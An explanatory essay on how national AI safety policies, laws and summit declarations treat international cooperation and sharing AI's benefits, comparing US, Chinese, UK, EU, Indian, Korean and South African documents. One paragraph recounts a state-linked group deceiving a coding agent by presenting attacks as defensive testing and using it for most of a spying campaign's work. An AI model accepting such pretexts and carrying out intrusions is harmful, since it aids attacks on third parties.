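# International cooperation and the equitable distribution of AI benefits as goals of national AI safety policy

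## What the two goals mean and why safety policies contain them

A national AI safety policy is the set of strategies, laws, orders, risk frameworks and agency mandates a government uses to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Many governments also include two other goals in these documents, working with other countries on AI and spreading its benefits widely. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, linked all three goals in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that 29 governments back. Narayan hoped that cooperation would bring "security, opportunity and growth for every nation and every citizen".

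The documents differ widely in how binding they are, so a promise to share AI's gains is hard to assess without knowing which kind of document contains it. A strategy, such as the one the Indian government's think tank released in 2018, states aims and priorities. A law or regulation creates duties that officials can enforce, as do China's rules on generative AI (AI that produces text and images), which took effect in August 2023. An executive order instructs a government's own agencies. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 mostly told American agencies to prepare assessments and recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A risk framework offers organisations a method for finding and managing risks, and a well-known one from the US National Institute of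 Standards and Technology is voluntary. A mandate sets the tasks of an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks.

Both goals are common enough that researchers use them as categories. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) breaks national strategies into their elements and lists safety and international cooperation among the objectives. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades policies on equitable access to AI's benefits, using a five-step scale that runs from no consideration to a comprehensive framework with targeted help for marginalised communities.

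### Frontier AI and the states that host it

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A general-purpose system can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) classes chatbots as general-purpose, but not self-driving cars. Developers train such a system by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output is useful. Training and running the system both take compute, meaning chips and data centres.

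Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI systems, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year. A frontier state is a country that hosts companies developing frontier AI, in practice chiefly the United States and China. Other countries depend on these states to some degree. Open-weight models reduce that dependence because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run or change the models. Casper and colleagues place these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

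### Knowledge, rules and restraint

"International cooperation" covers at least three activities, and they ask very different things of a government.

Exchanging knowledge is the least demanding form of cooperation. Boeing and Airbus compete, yet they work together on aviation safety information and standards, and Casper and colleagues think competitors could cooperate on much AI safety research in the same way. They call such topics "areas of mutual interest" because helping a competitor with them does the helper little harm, while a few bad accidents anywhere could turn the public against the technology everywhere.

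Agreeing on rules is harder because it requires governments to change what their own companies may do. The Carnegie Endowment expected progress to begin with non-binding declarations because treaties take years to negotiate and ratify. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is an early example. But a state can sign a declaration, benefit from the other signatories' caution and ignore its own commitments at home.

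States restrain one another by agreeing not to build certain AI systems, or to build them only within limits. Each gives up something that a rival might secretly keep, so someone has to check compliance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedent. Its members believed strongly in the nuclear danger, so they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency that they might otherwise have thought too costly or too great an intrusion on their sovereignty. A similar agreement on AI would depend on whether governments believe AI is comparably dangerous. As evidence, the paper cites a 2023 statement on the risk signed by leading AI figures in both the United States and China, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of what a defence ministry would accept.

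### What there is to distribute, and to whom

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Equitable distribution is a stricter idea. It requires that the resulting division be fair, and a scheme can widen access a good deal while leaving the division very unequal. Four different things may be up for division:

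- access to AI, which is the ability to use the systems
- the means to build it, such as compute, data, skilled people and technical know-how
- income from it, whether company profits or the tax on them
- a say in its governance, that is, a seat where others negotiate the rules

A country can have one of these and lack the rest. Most of the world could already use the leading chatbots in early 2025, but Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of one advanced model through its paid programming interface cost about $18 a month, or about 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices per unit of text were falling fast, but about a third of the world's population lacked reliable internet, which was a more persistent barrier.

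A country with cheap access to AI would still be using systems that foreigners design and can withdraw. Some governments therefore care more about having the means to build AI and about technological self-determination, which is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology by its own values without undue outside control. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a study co-led from Beijing and Cambridge, treats equal development and representation in rule-making as parts of safety governance.

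Distribution between countries also differs from distribution within one. A programme that retrains American office workers spreads the gains inside the United States but does nothing for Ethiopia. Money from a frontier state to a poor country's government narrows the gap between the two countries but may never reach that country's poor. The criteria in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* mostly concern domestic distribution (income, location, digital literacy, ownership of devices), so a government could presumably score well on them without sharing anything abroad.

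Automation can widen inequality within and between countries at the same time. Dennis and colleagues cite US data showing that industries and regions that adopted more industrial robots became more productive, while workers' share of income fell. They also expect that AI that replaces workers could erode the advantage many low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income threshold) now have in labour-intensive work.

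### Safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses a distinction from economics to explain why a government would pay for safety that benefits people in other countries. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others out. An oil reserve is both. Ocean fish are rivalrous but not excludable, and a satellite network is excludable but not rivalrous. A public good, such as a stable climate, is neither, because no country uses it up and no country can deny it to another. Protection from AI disasters is largely a public good too.

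AI harms cross borders. In September 2025 the American company Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators deceived Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the attacks as defensive testing, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and humans had to check the model's results because some of them were made up. Still, the safeguards in an American product had failed, and operators whom Anthropic linked to China could use it against victims anywhere.

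Countries tend to underpay for public goods. Suppose a safety measure costs 30 and is worth 5 to each of ten countries. Together they gain 50 by spending 30, but a country that pays alone spends 30 to get 5. In general, with *n* countries, a cost *c* and a benefit *b* to each, the measure is worth having when *nb* > *c*, but a single country will pay for it only when *b* > *c*. When only the first condition holds, the measure goes unfunded unless the countries agree to share the cost, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Rivalry makes this worse, since a state may fear that its competitor will spend the money it saves on offensive AI. But an actor with so much at stake that *b* > *c* for it alone will provide the good regardless, and a frontier state could be in that position for some kinds of safety.

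Who should pay for AI safety depends on how each kind of protection is produced. Only one laboratory needs to develop a new technique for proving that software behaves as intended, and then everyone can use it. Shared testing standards improve as more countries contribute. Other protection depends on the least protected country, as with infectious disease, where an outbreak can start in one country without surveillance and spread to the rest. The two goals overlap most directly in this last case. A rich country that pays for a poorer one's monitoring and incident response is providing capacity building (training, funding and institutional help to use, develop or regulate AI) and also making itself safer.

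Blomquist and colleagues take two objections to this framing seriously. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may find it easier to do less. Critics of climate diplomacy have also complained that the language of global public goods was used to impose uniform duties for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused, and developing countries could fairly say the same about AI. Both objections concern who should bear the cost and don't refute the economics.

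Suppliers can exclude people from the benefits of AI, but safety from AI is hard to withhold from anyone. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Because access to AI is easy to withhold, it can be offered in exchange for help with safety.

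### Why a safety policy might include distribution

Fairness is the most obvious motive for sharing AI's benefits. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues see a risk that AI's gains will go mainly to rich countries and owners of capital. They also present the counterargument that markets may spread the benefits unaided, since people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2. However, downloads are weak evidence about people without internet access. Fairness would be a reason to share the benefits even if AI were harmless, so it does not explain why safety policies promise to share them, but three other motives do.

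Safety policies include benefit sharing partly to give other countries a reason to accept safety rules. A government with a small AI industry may see such rules as restrictions that the leading countries did not face when they built their own industries. Developing countries had the same worry about limits on emissions, and the UN climate convention addressed it with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". For AI, frontier states could offer conditional access, meaning access to AI or compute in return for safety, security or political commitments. Dennis and colleagues mention Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers, as a model for such a bargain.

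Sharing the benefits of AI might also reduce the pressure to race to build powerful systems. A country that will receive part of the gains whoever comes first has less reason to skip safety tests in order to win. But this works only if the country believes the promise, and the record of foreign aid gives it reason for doubt. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. In some models of racing, however, sharing the technology itself, rather than income from it, can draw a lagging country into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

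Sharing AI can also bring influence abroad. Countries that rely on another country's chips and models become its customers, and perhaps its supporters when governments negotiate over AI. American officials have described the spread of American AI as a way to counter rivals in emerging markets, and China's government has made "shared benefits" a principle of its AI diplomacy. But sharing also has drawbacks for the country that shares. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists sharing access and benefits among the disadvantages for the United States of bringing allies into a joint frontier AI project, although the allies' presence might make adversaries less afraid of the project.

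These motives can all lead to the same wording in a policy document, but they imply different recipients. A government motivated by fairness would direct benefits to the poorest countries, with few conditions. One that wants compliance with safety rules needs benefits it can withdraw, and one that wants less racing would direct them to the countries most likely to race. A government seeking influence would favour allies and contested markets. The power to withdraw benefits gives the giver useful leverage, but a recipient that cares about self-determination would see it as a means of coercion.

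### The conflict with security

A chip or a model that helps a hospital abroad can also help a rival's army. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a cheap and capable open-weight model in January 2025, is an example of both. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the public announcements of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found that 48 of them had announced 58 deployments of DeepSeek models by late June. Thirty-five were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 with recommending treatment or medication. Only 21 of the announcements mentioned any assessment before use, so it is uncertain how much patients gained.

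The Chinese military sought the same models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe an army unit that asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for help controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a military laboratory had sought sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which fall under American export controls (legal rules that forbid supplying listed goods, software or services abroad, or require a licence to do so). DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so the hospitals and the army units both depended on that hardware.

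The two analysts conclude that more American compute will likely strengthen China's military AI. They concede that procurement notices cannot show how widely the military uses AI or whether it received what it requested. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of notices naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. It also quotes Chinese military researchers who found the models' tactical output unstable. There is good evidence that civilian AI reaches the Chinese military, but little evidence of how much stronger it makes the military.

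A supplier's ability to separate the two uses depends on what it provides. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Nobody can recall published weights, and at least 37 of the 58 hospital deployments were private installations of the kind that published weights make possible. Chips that have been delivered will run whatever their owner loads onto them.

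Chinese institutions interpret the same facts differently. The World Internet Conference calls export controls zero-sum and says they have not effectively stopped AI from spreading, but have made it harder to cooperate on risks that threaten everyone. The disagreement depends partly on whether the controls slow a rival's army enough to justify the harm to hospitals and diplomacy, which neither side has settled.

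States can share much safety information without also sharing capabilities. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to help prevent satellite collisions. In AI, Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols, incident procedures and tools for detecting harmful content as safety work that states can separate from capability. Research into how models work internally is harder to separate, because it may both improve oversight and help someone build a stronger system.

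## How national policies word the two goals

Fairness, safety, racing and influence each point to different recipients, so the recipients a government names are some evidence of its motive. The opening paragraphs of a policy are poor evidence, because nearly every government promises there to benefit everyone. Five questions help to find the details further down:

- With whom will the government cooperate?
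- What will it share?
- Who benefits: its own citizens, its allies or everyone?
- What duty, budget or deadline backs the promise?
- What exception does the government make for security?

### The documents and their later versions

American wording has changed the most. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), states both goals more broadly than Donald Trump's later AI Action Plan. Most of the order's eight principles concern Americans, but the last commits the government to international work so that AI "benefits the whole world". Trump revoked the order and, in July 2025, published his plan, which lists recommended actions for federal agencies. The White House's public summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens by declaring a race for "global dominance".

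Trump added to the plan in June 2026 with an order that encourages developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees that order and a national security memorandum from the same week as a turn towards caution. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI of any kind.

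The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. Bias is partly about whom AI serves badly, so the change removed one kind of fairness from the institute's work. Andy Burnham's government moved the institute into the prime minister's department in July 2026 and announced further commitments in November.

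China's documents build on one another. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 affirms that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive blocs. TC260, a national standards committee, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) to implement that initiative, and released version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan, and followed it in July 2026 with an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development.

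The firmest texts are laws. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone some of the main duties it imposes. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. India's government chose guidelines over a new law in November 2025. South Africa published a draft national policy for comment on 10 April 2026, but the responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it about two weeks later because its reference list contained fictitious sources, apparently generated by AI.

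| Document | Partners | What to share | Beneficiaries | Duty, money or deadline | Security exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Allies, partners and "competitors" | Safety principles, standards, development guidance | Mostly Americans; "the whole world" in one principle | Agency deadlines of 180 to 365 days; no money of its own | Leaves out military and intelligence work |
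| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Members of "America's AI alliance" | American chips, models, software and standards, for sale | American workers and firms; allied buyers | Tasks for named agencies | US security terms for buyers; export controls |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies and their auditors | Safety practices | "The American people and the world" | Voluntary | None reported |
| UK commitments, November 2026 | All nations, chiefly through the G20 | The AI Security Institute's expertise | Mainly the British public | £500 million; a cyber security bill | Keep AI from "bad actors" |
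| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | All countries, under the UN | AI knowledge, open-source technology | All countries, especially developing ones | None | Asks for military restraint |
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | All countries, mainly through the UN | Infrastructure, laboratories, training, data, open-source tools | Especially the Global South | None | Free flow only of "non-sensitive" technology |
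| China's Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | UN, APEC, G20, BRICS | Governance practice, technical achievements | "All of humanity" | Non-binding guidance, revised yearly | None announced |
| India's guidelines, 2025 | Other governments and safety institutes | Safety research | Mainly Indians | No new law; separate national AI budget | Left to existing law |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Member states; others by agreement | Recognition of testing bodies | People and small firms in the EU | Binding, with fines | Excludes military, defence and national security |
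| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | Foreign research and trade partners | Joint research | Koreans, small firms, regional clusters | Binding, with small fines | Excludes AI solely for defence or security |
| South Africa's draft, 2026 (withdrawn) | International safety bodies | Safety guidelines | South Africans and "a developing Africa" | Three-year roadmap; funding unclear | None specific |

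The firmest duties in the table mostly protect people at home, and statements that name all of humanity as the beneficiary usually impose no binding duties. Biden's order is a partial exception because it gave officials deadlines for work abroad, though that work consisted of plans and publications. The table covers eleven well-known documents, not a random sample, so the pattern could be weaker across all the world's strategies.

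### An American and a Chinese passage

The American and Chinese plans of July 2025 both contain a passage on supplying AI to other countries, but comparing them on the five questions shows that they have little else in common.

The American plan, kept by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), offers technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It has no list of members and no procedure for joining, so in practice Washington decides who the partners are. The offer covers "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards", which groups of American companies would sell as a package. One reason the administration gave for the offer is that countries America fails to supply will turn to its rivals.

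The plan tasks the Department of Commerce with collecting proposals and names five other bodies, among them the Export-Import Bank, to help close deals. It sets no date, but Trump signed a separate order that gave Commerce 90 days to set up the scheme, called the American AI Exports Program (Federal Register, 2025). The same passage of the plan requires every deal to meet security requirements that the United States has approved.

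The nearest equivalent in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the twelfth of its thirteen points, which is to "encourage leading countries in AI to take concrete actions" for developing countries. The givers are therefore all the leading countries, presumably including the United States, and any developing country can receive. The plan lists AI infrastructure, joint laboratories, training programmes, datasets, and platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. It also includes events to match suppliers with buyers, so the Chinese offer is partly commercial.

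The beneficiaries are developing countries, with special attention to women and children. The plan names no ministry, sum of money or date, and the word "encourage" commits a government to very little. The passage itself contains no security condition, but the fifth point, on open-source software, limits what should be shared by calling for an "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The plan does not define "non-sensitive", which presumably leaves the owner of a technology free to decide what qualifies.

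Under the American text, an official in a poor country has an office to write to and might get a bank loan, provided the country accepts American conditions and can afford the package. The Chinese text offered more, on easier terms, but in July 2025 it included no way to apply.

China's government has since added some detail. The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates economic planning, issued the July 2026 plan with other departments. Its eight initiatives include wider access to compute and joint work on safety governance, according to LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). On the same day, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised to enable 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system, as Beijing Review's *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026) reports. The training offer is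 small, at about 1,000 places a year for all developing countries together, but others can check the number.

### Whose workers, whose regions

"Benefits for all" usually means all of a country's own people. Biden's order uses both this meaning and a global one. Its third and fourth principles concern people in the United States. The third promises workers a "seat at the table", including through collective bargaining, and job training so that they share in new opportunities. The fourth deals with discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. Only the eighth extends to other countries, where Biden wrote of AI that would help the whole world "rather than exacerbating inequities". He did not say which inequities, but the context suggests those between countries as well as within them.

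The Trump administration calls its approach a "worker-first AI agenda", and it too focuses on American workers. The Action Plan recommends a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effect on jobs, tax-free reimbursement when employers pay for AI training, and apprenticeships for the electricians and air-conditioning technicians whom data centres need. Most of this would use existing money. The plan also says the department should draw on "available discretionary funding, where appropriate" for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

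The plan recommends that agencies with discretionary AI funds consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. This could also affect how the gains spread between American regions, since a worker in a state with strict AI laws might receive less federal help than one in a neighboring state with looser ones. The administration justified the recommendation as a way to avoid waste and said it would not interfere with "prudent laws" that are not unduly restrictive. But the plan does not define "prudent", so a state legislature would have to guess which of its laws might reduce its funding.

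Equity has become a point of dispute in American policy, though the dispute has been about fairness among Americans. Biden made civil rights a condition of good AI policy, while Trump's plan called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. Supporters see the change as a return to neutral, technical risk management. Critics see it as removing some of the language for asking who bears the harm from the government's main guide to AI risk.

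Britain's November commitments are also mostly domestic. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The government also promised to pass a bill that requires essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. However, because the £500 million is a single figure, people outside the Treasury cannot tell how much would pay for testing that helps other countries and how much for protecting British councils.

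India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology based its guidelines on seven principles, which it calls sutras, including one that puts people first and another on fairness and equity. Funding comes from a separate programme, the IndiaAI Mission, for which the cabinet approved about 103.7 billion rupees in 2024 (roughly $1.25 billion at the time). Part of this money subsidises compute for Indian start-ups and researchers. The subsidy redistributes the means to build AI, which many governments promise only in general terms. It does so only within India, but this can still widen access a great deal because India has more than a sixth of the world's population.

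The stated purpose of South Korea's AI Basic Act combines citizens' rights and quality of life with national competitiveness. The act supports small firms and lets the government designate regional clusters for AI companies. It treats international cooperation together with helping Korean companies enter foreign markets. The EU AI Act also supports small companies, by giving them priority in "regulatory sandboxes", where they can test products under a regulator's supervision. Its safeguards protect people in the EU, wherever the supplier is based. People elsewhere may benefit if a company finds it cheaper to make one safe product for every market, but European regulators have no obligation to them.

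The withdrawn South African draft falls between the national and global meanings of equitable distribution. Its vision statement refers to "a developing Africa", so the intended benefits extend to the continent. Its detailed measures are domestic: tools for rural areas, digital translation across the country's twelve official languages, and an insurance fund for people whom AI harms when nobody can establish who is liable. Critics noted that the draft did little to address the cost of internet access in rural areas or the country's dependence on foreign hardware. Both gaps matter because, for example, people who cannot afford to go online cannot use the translation tools.

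Outside Africa, China makes the clearest promises to poorer countries. Three of the thirteen points in its 2025 plan name the Global South or developing countries as recipients. Its safety framework uses even wider terms. In the announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an official who helped prepare that version hoped that "all of humanity benefits".

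The official wording for version 3.0 varies slightly. The release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), refers to benefiting humankind (*renlei*). Three days later, a broadcaster's account of expert views, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), referred to benefiting "the people" (*renmin*), a word Chinese officials often use for their own public. The difference may not be significant, since a researcher at a state institute said in the same account that China attaches importance to helping the Global South build AI capacity.

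The governments in the table offer other countries access, training, equipment or a say in the rules, and some offer these only for sale. None offers other countries a share of the income from AI.

### How common the wording is

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) coded the ethical principles in 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Justice or fairness appeared in 68 documents, beneficence (promoting good) in 41, and solidarity in only 6. Solidarity is the closest of the three to equitable distribution, because the documents that mentioned it mostly discussed safety nets for workers and the sharing of AI's gains.

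The count supports the suspicion that governments and companies endorse fairness far more readily than redistribution. But the sample mixes public and private documents and predates the current generation of chatbots. It also includes no document that an African or South American country issued on its own, though governments there might be expected to write more about the division between rich and poor states. And a code for "fairness" records only that the idea is present, so a promise to remove bias from hiring software would count the same as a promise to build data centres in Ethiopia.

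How a document orders its priorities can be more revealing than whether it uses a particular word. The international part of the American plan has seven headings. One covers supplying AI to other countries, three cover restricting what adversaries can obtain, and the others cover Chinese influence in international bodies, national security testing and biosecurity. The administration wants international cooperation largely on these restrictions. It asks partners to adopt American export controls, and it proposes using tariffs and other trade rules to pressure partners that sell what American companies may not.

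### Security exceptions

Governments write security exceptions in two ways. Some exempt their own armed forces and intelligence services from the rules, and others limit what foreigners may receive.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to member states. South Korea has a similar exclusion. Biden told the State Department to expand cooperation "outside of military and intelligence areas", and set the same limit on work on technical standards. These exclusions make agreement easier, because a government can promise to cooperate on civilian AI without opening its defence programmes to outsiders. However, they also leave some of the most dangerous uses out of the text. China's 2023 initiative does mention military uses and calls on major powers in particular to be prudent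 with them, but it includes no way to check that they are.

Limits on who can receive AI technology affect distribution more directly. The American plan combines an offer to allies with a warning against adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". China makes an exception for sensitive technology within a general appeal for openness. The Chinese wording is friendlier, but either text would let a government refuse almost any request. A foreign ministry reading the American text can at least see in advance that politics will affect the answer.

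Biden's order differs from both because he wanted to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". He could include competitors because the order offered them principles and guidance, which transfer little capability. Trump's plan offers chips and models, which are much harder to share with a rival.

### Is the wording decorative?

Most of these sentences are arguably symbolic. Biden's order created no right that anyone could enforce in court, and it made all its duties "subject to the availability of appropriations". China's 2025 plan has no budget. The White House Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

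Most of the generous phrases in these policies could be deleted without changing any official's work, but deleting the phrases that limit who benefits would change policy in practice. If Biden had left out "the whole world", the State Department would still have owed him the same reports. The Labor Department would have the same tasks without the words "worker-first". But if the Trump administration deleted the reference to countries that join its alliance, the export scheme would have different customers.

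The accord's reference to the world may add little to its commitments. Its signatories wrote that they wanted a positive future "for the American people and the world", in the text quoted by webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They committed their companies to four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Press accounts of the terms mention no duty to foreign governments and no sharing of benefits.

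The accord could still benefit people abroad, since an audit that leads a company to fix a dangerous model also protects users in Kenya. But the controls would produce that benefit even if the signatories had not mentioned the world.

It is unclear how far the signatories will go. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Earlier, in June, when Trump signed his order on early access to models, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told reporters that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that the government needs the power to block a dangerous release (CGTN, 2026).

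Goals stated in one policy document can become tasks in the next. Biden gave the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) 365 days to publish a guide to AI in global development and a research agenda on AI outside the United States. They met the deadline, releasing both in September 2024. The export passage in Trump's plan was acted on faster. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* records that the Commerce Department issued its first solicitation for the export scheme in October 2025, three months after the plan. In China, the 2023 initiative led to the safety frameworks, and the general language about sharing eventually led to a number of training places and a plan from an economic ministry.

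Governments also behave as if wording matters. Trump's administration had officials remove terms from a voluntary risk framework, and British ministers renamed an institute that was little more than a year old. Politicians also change names to please voters, so neither act proves that the words had practical force, but in both cases the new wording came with new instructions about what staff should work on.

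A policy document with no budget of its own may still be funded through a separate law or budget. An American president cannot appropriate money by executive order, and India funds AI outside its guidelines. Without such a law, a promise depends on whoever holds office. The international duties in Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked them, and the administration then dismantled USAID, which had shared responsibility for the development guide. The EU AI Act is much harder to undo, because the Commission cannot amend it without the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states.

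The firm promises are mostly domestic, partly because a legislature answers to voters at home, who can punish it for neglecting their jobs or hospitals. A farmer in Malawi cannot vote in Washington, Beijing or Brussels, or go to court to enforce a policy's statement that AI should benefit humanity. A foreign government is better placed to object when a promise is not kept, particularly if it has a signed agreement.

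## How governments negotiate the two goals with each other

A signed agreement between governments usually begins as one government's draft. For a summit, the host circulates the draft, and officials from the other delegations spend weeks or months arguing over it. By convention they put square brackets around disputed phrases, which they try to settle before the ministers arrive. Delegations at most of these meetings decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a text passes when no participant objects strongly enough to block it.

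A text that needs every government's consent can include only sentences that all of them accept, so adding a government can reduce the number of usable sentences but never increase it. Negotiators can get around this by trading, so that a government accepts a sentence it dislikes in return for one it wants, or by weakening a sentence with qualifiers such as "voluntary" or "on mutually agreed terms" until no government objects. In September 2026, for example, G20 ministers used "voluntary" three times in one sentence about training workers.

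The G20 consists of nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Its presidency went from Brazil in 2024 to South Africa in 2025 and the United States in 2026, and Britain takes over in 2027. The host has a good deal of power because it chooses the subjects and drafts the text, which other members must ask to change. If consensus fails, the host can publish a chair's statement, which records the discussion but commits nobody. The international AI summits have no fixed membership, so a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign. Almost everything the G20 and the summits produce is voluntary.

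### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak's government insisted on inviting China, although other countries reportedly objected and some members of parliament were uneasy. The British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, judged that including all the relevant parties was the summit's singular success (BFPG, 2023). It was responding to critics who had pointed to how few world leaders planned to attend.

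Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration, as did the EU. Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety* reproduces the text. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

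The Bletchley Declaration used softer language on access than on frontier risks. Its signatories "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks, but only "welcome" development policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, Bletchley's focus on extreme risks complemented work on benefit sharing already under way at the UN, the G20 and elsewhere. Money for access came from outside the declaration. Quartz reported that the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, announced a $100 million fund with the United States and other donors to help African countries share in AI's benefits and to bring 46 African languages into AI models.

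South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration that safety, innovation and inclusivity are linked goals. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that gives real help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. They also supported narrowing digital divides, without naming a sum or a date. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign, and its government does not seem to have publicly explained why. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

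France and India gave the Paris summit of February 2025 a much wider agenda. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and one of its priorities was to make AI accessible to reduce digital divides. Governments, companies and foundations also launched Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. The signatories added little to what ministers had agreed on safety in Seoul.

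The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

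More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and no leading AI power refused. They supported voluntary schemes to widen access, including a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI. They also agreed that AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust, but did not take up the Seoul summit's work on thresholds. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI, so the American endorsement evidently did not mean that the country was willing to accept rules.

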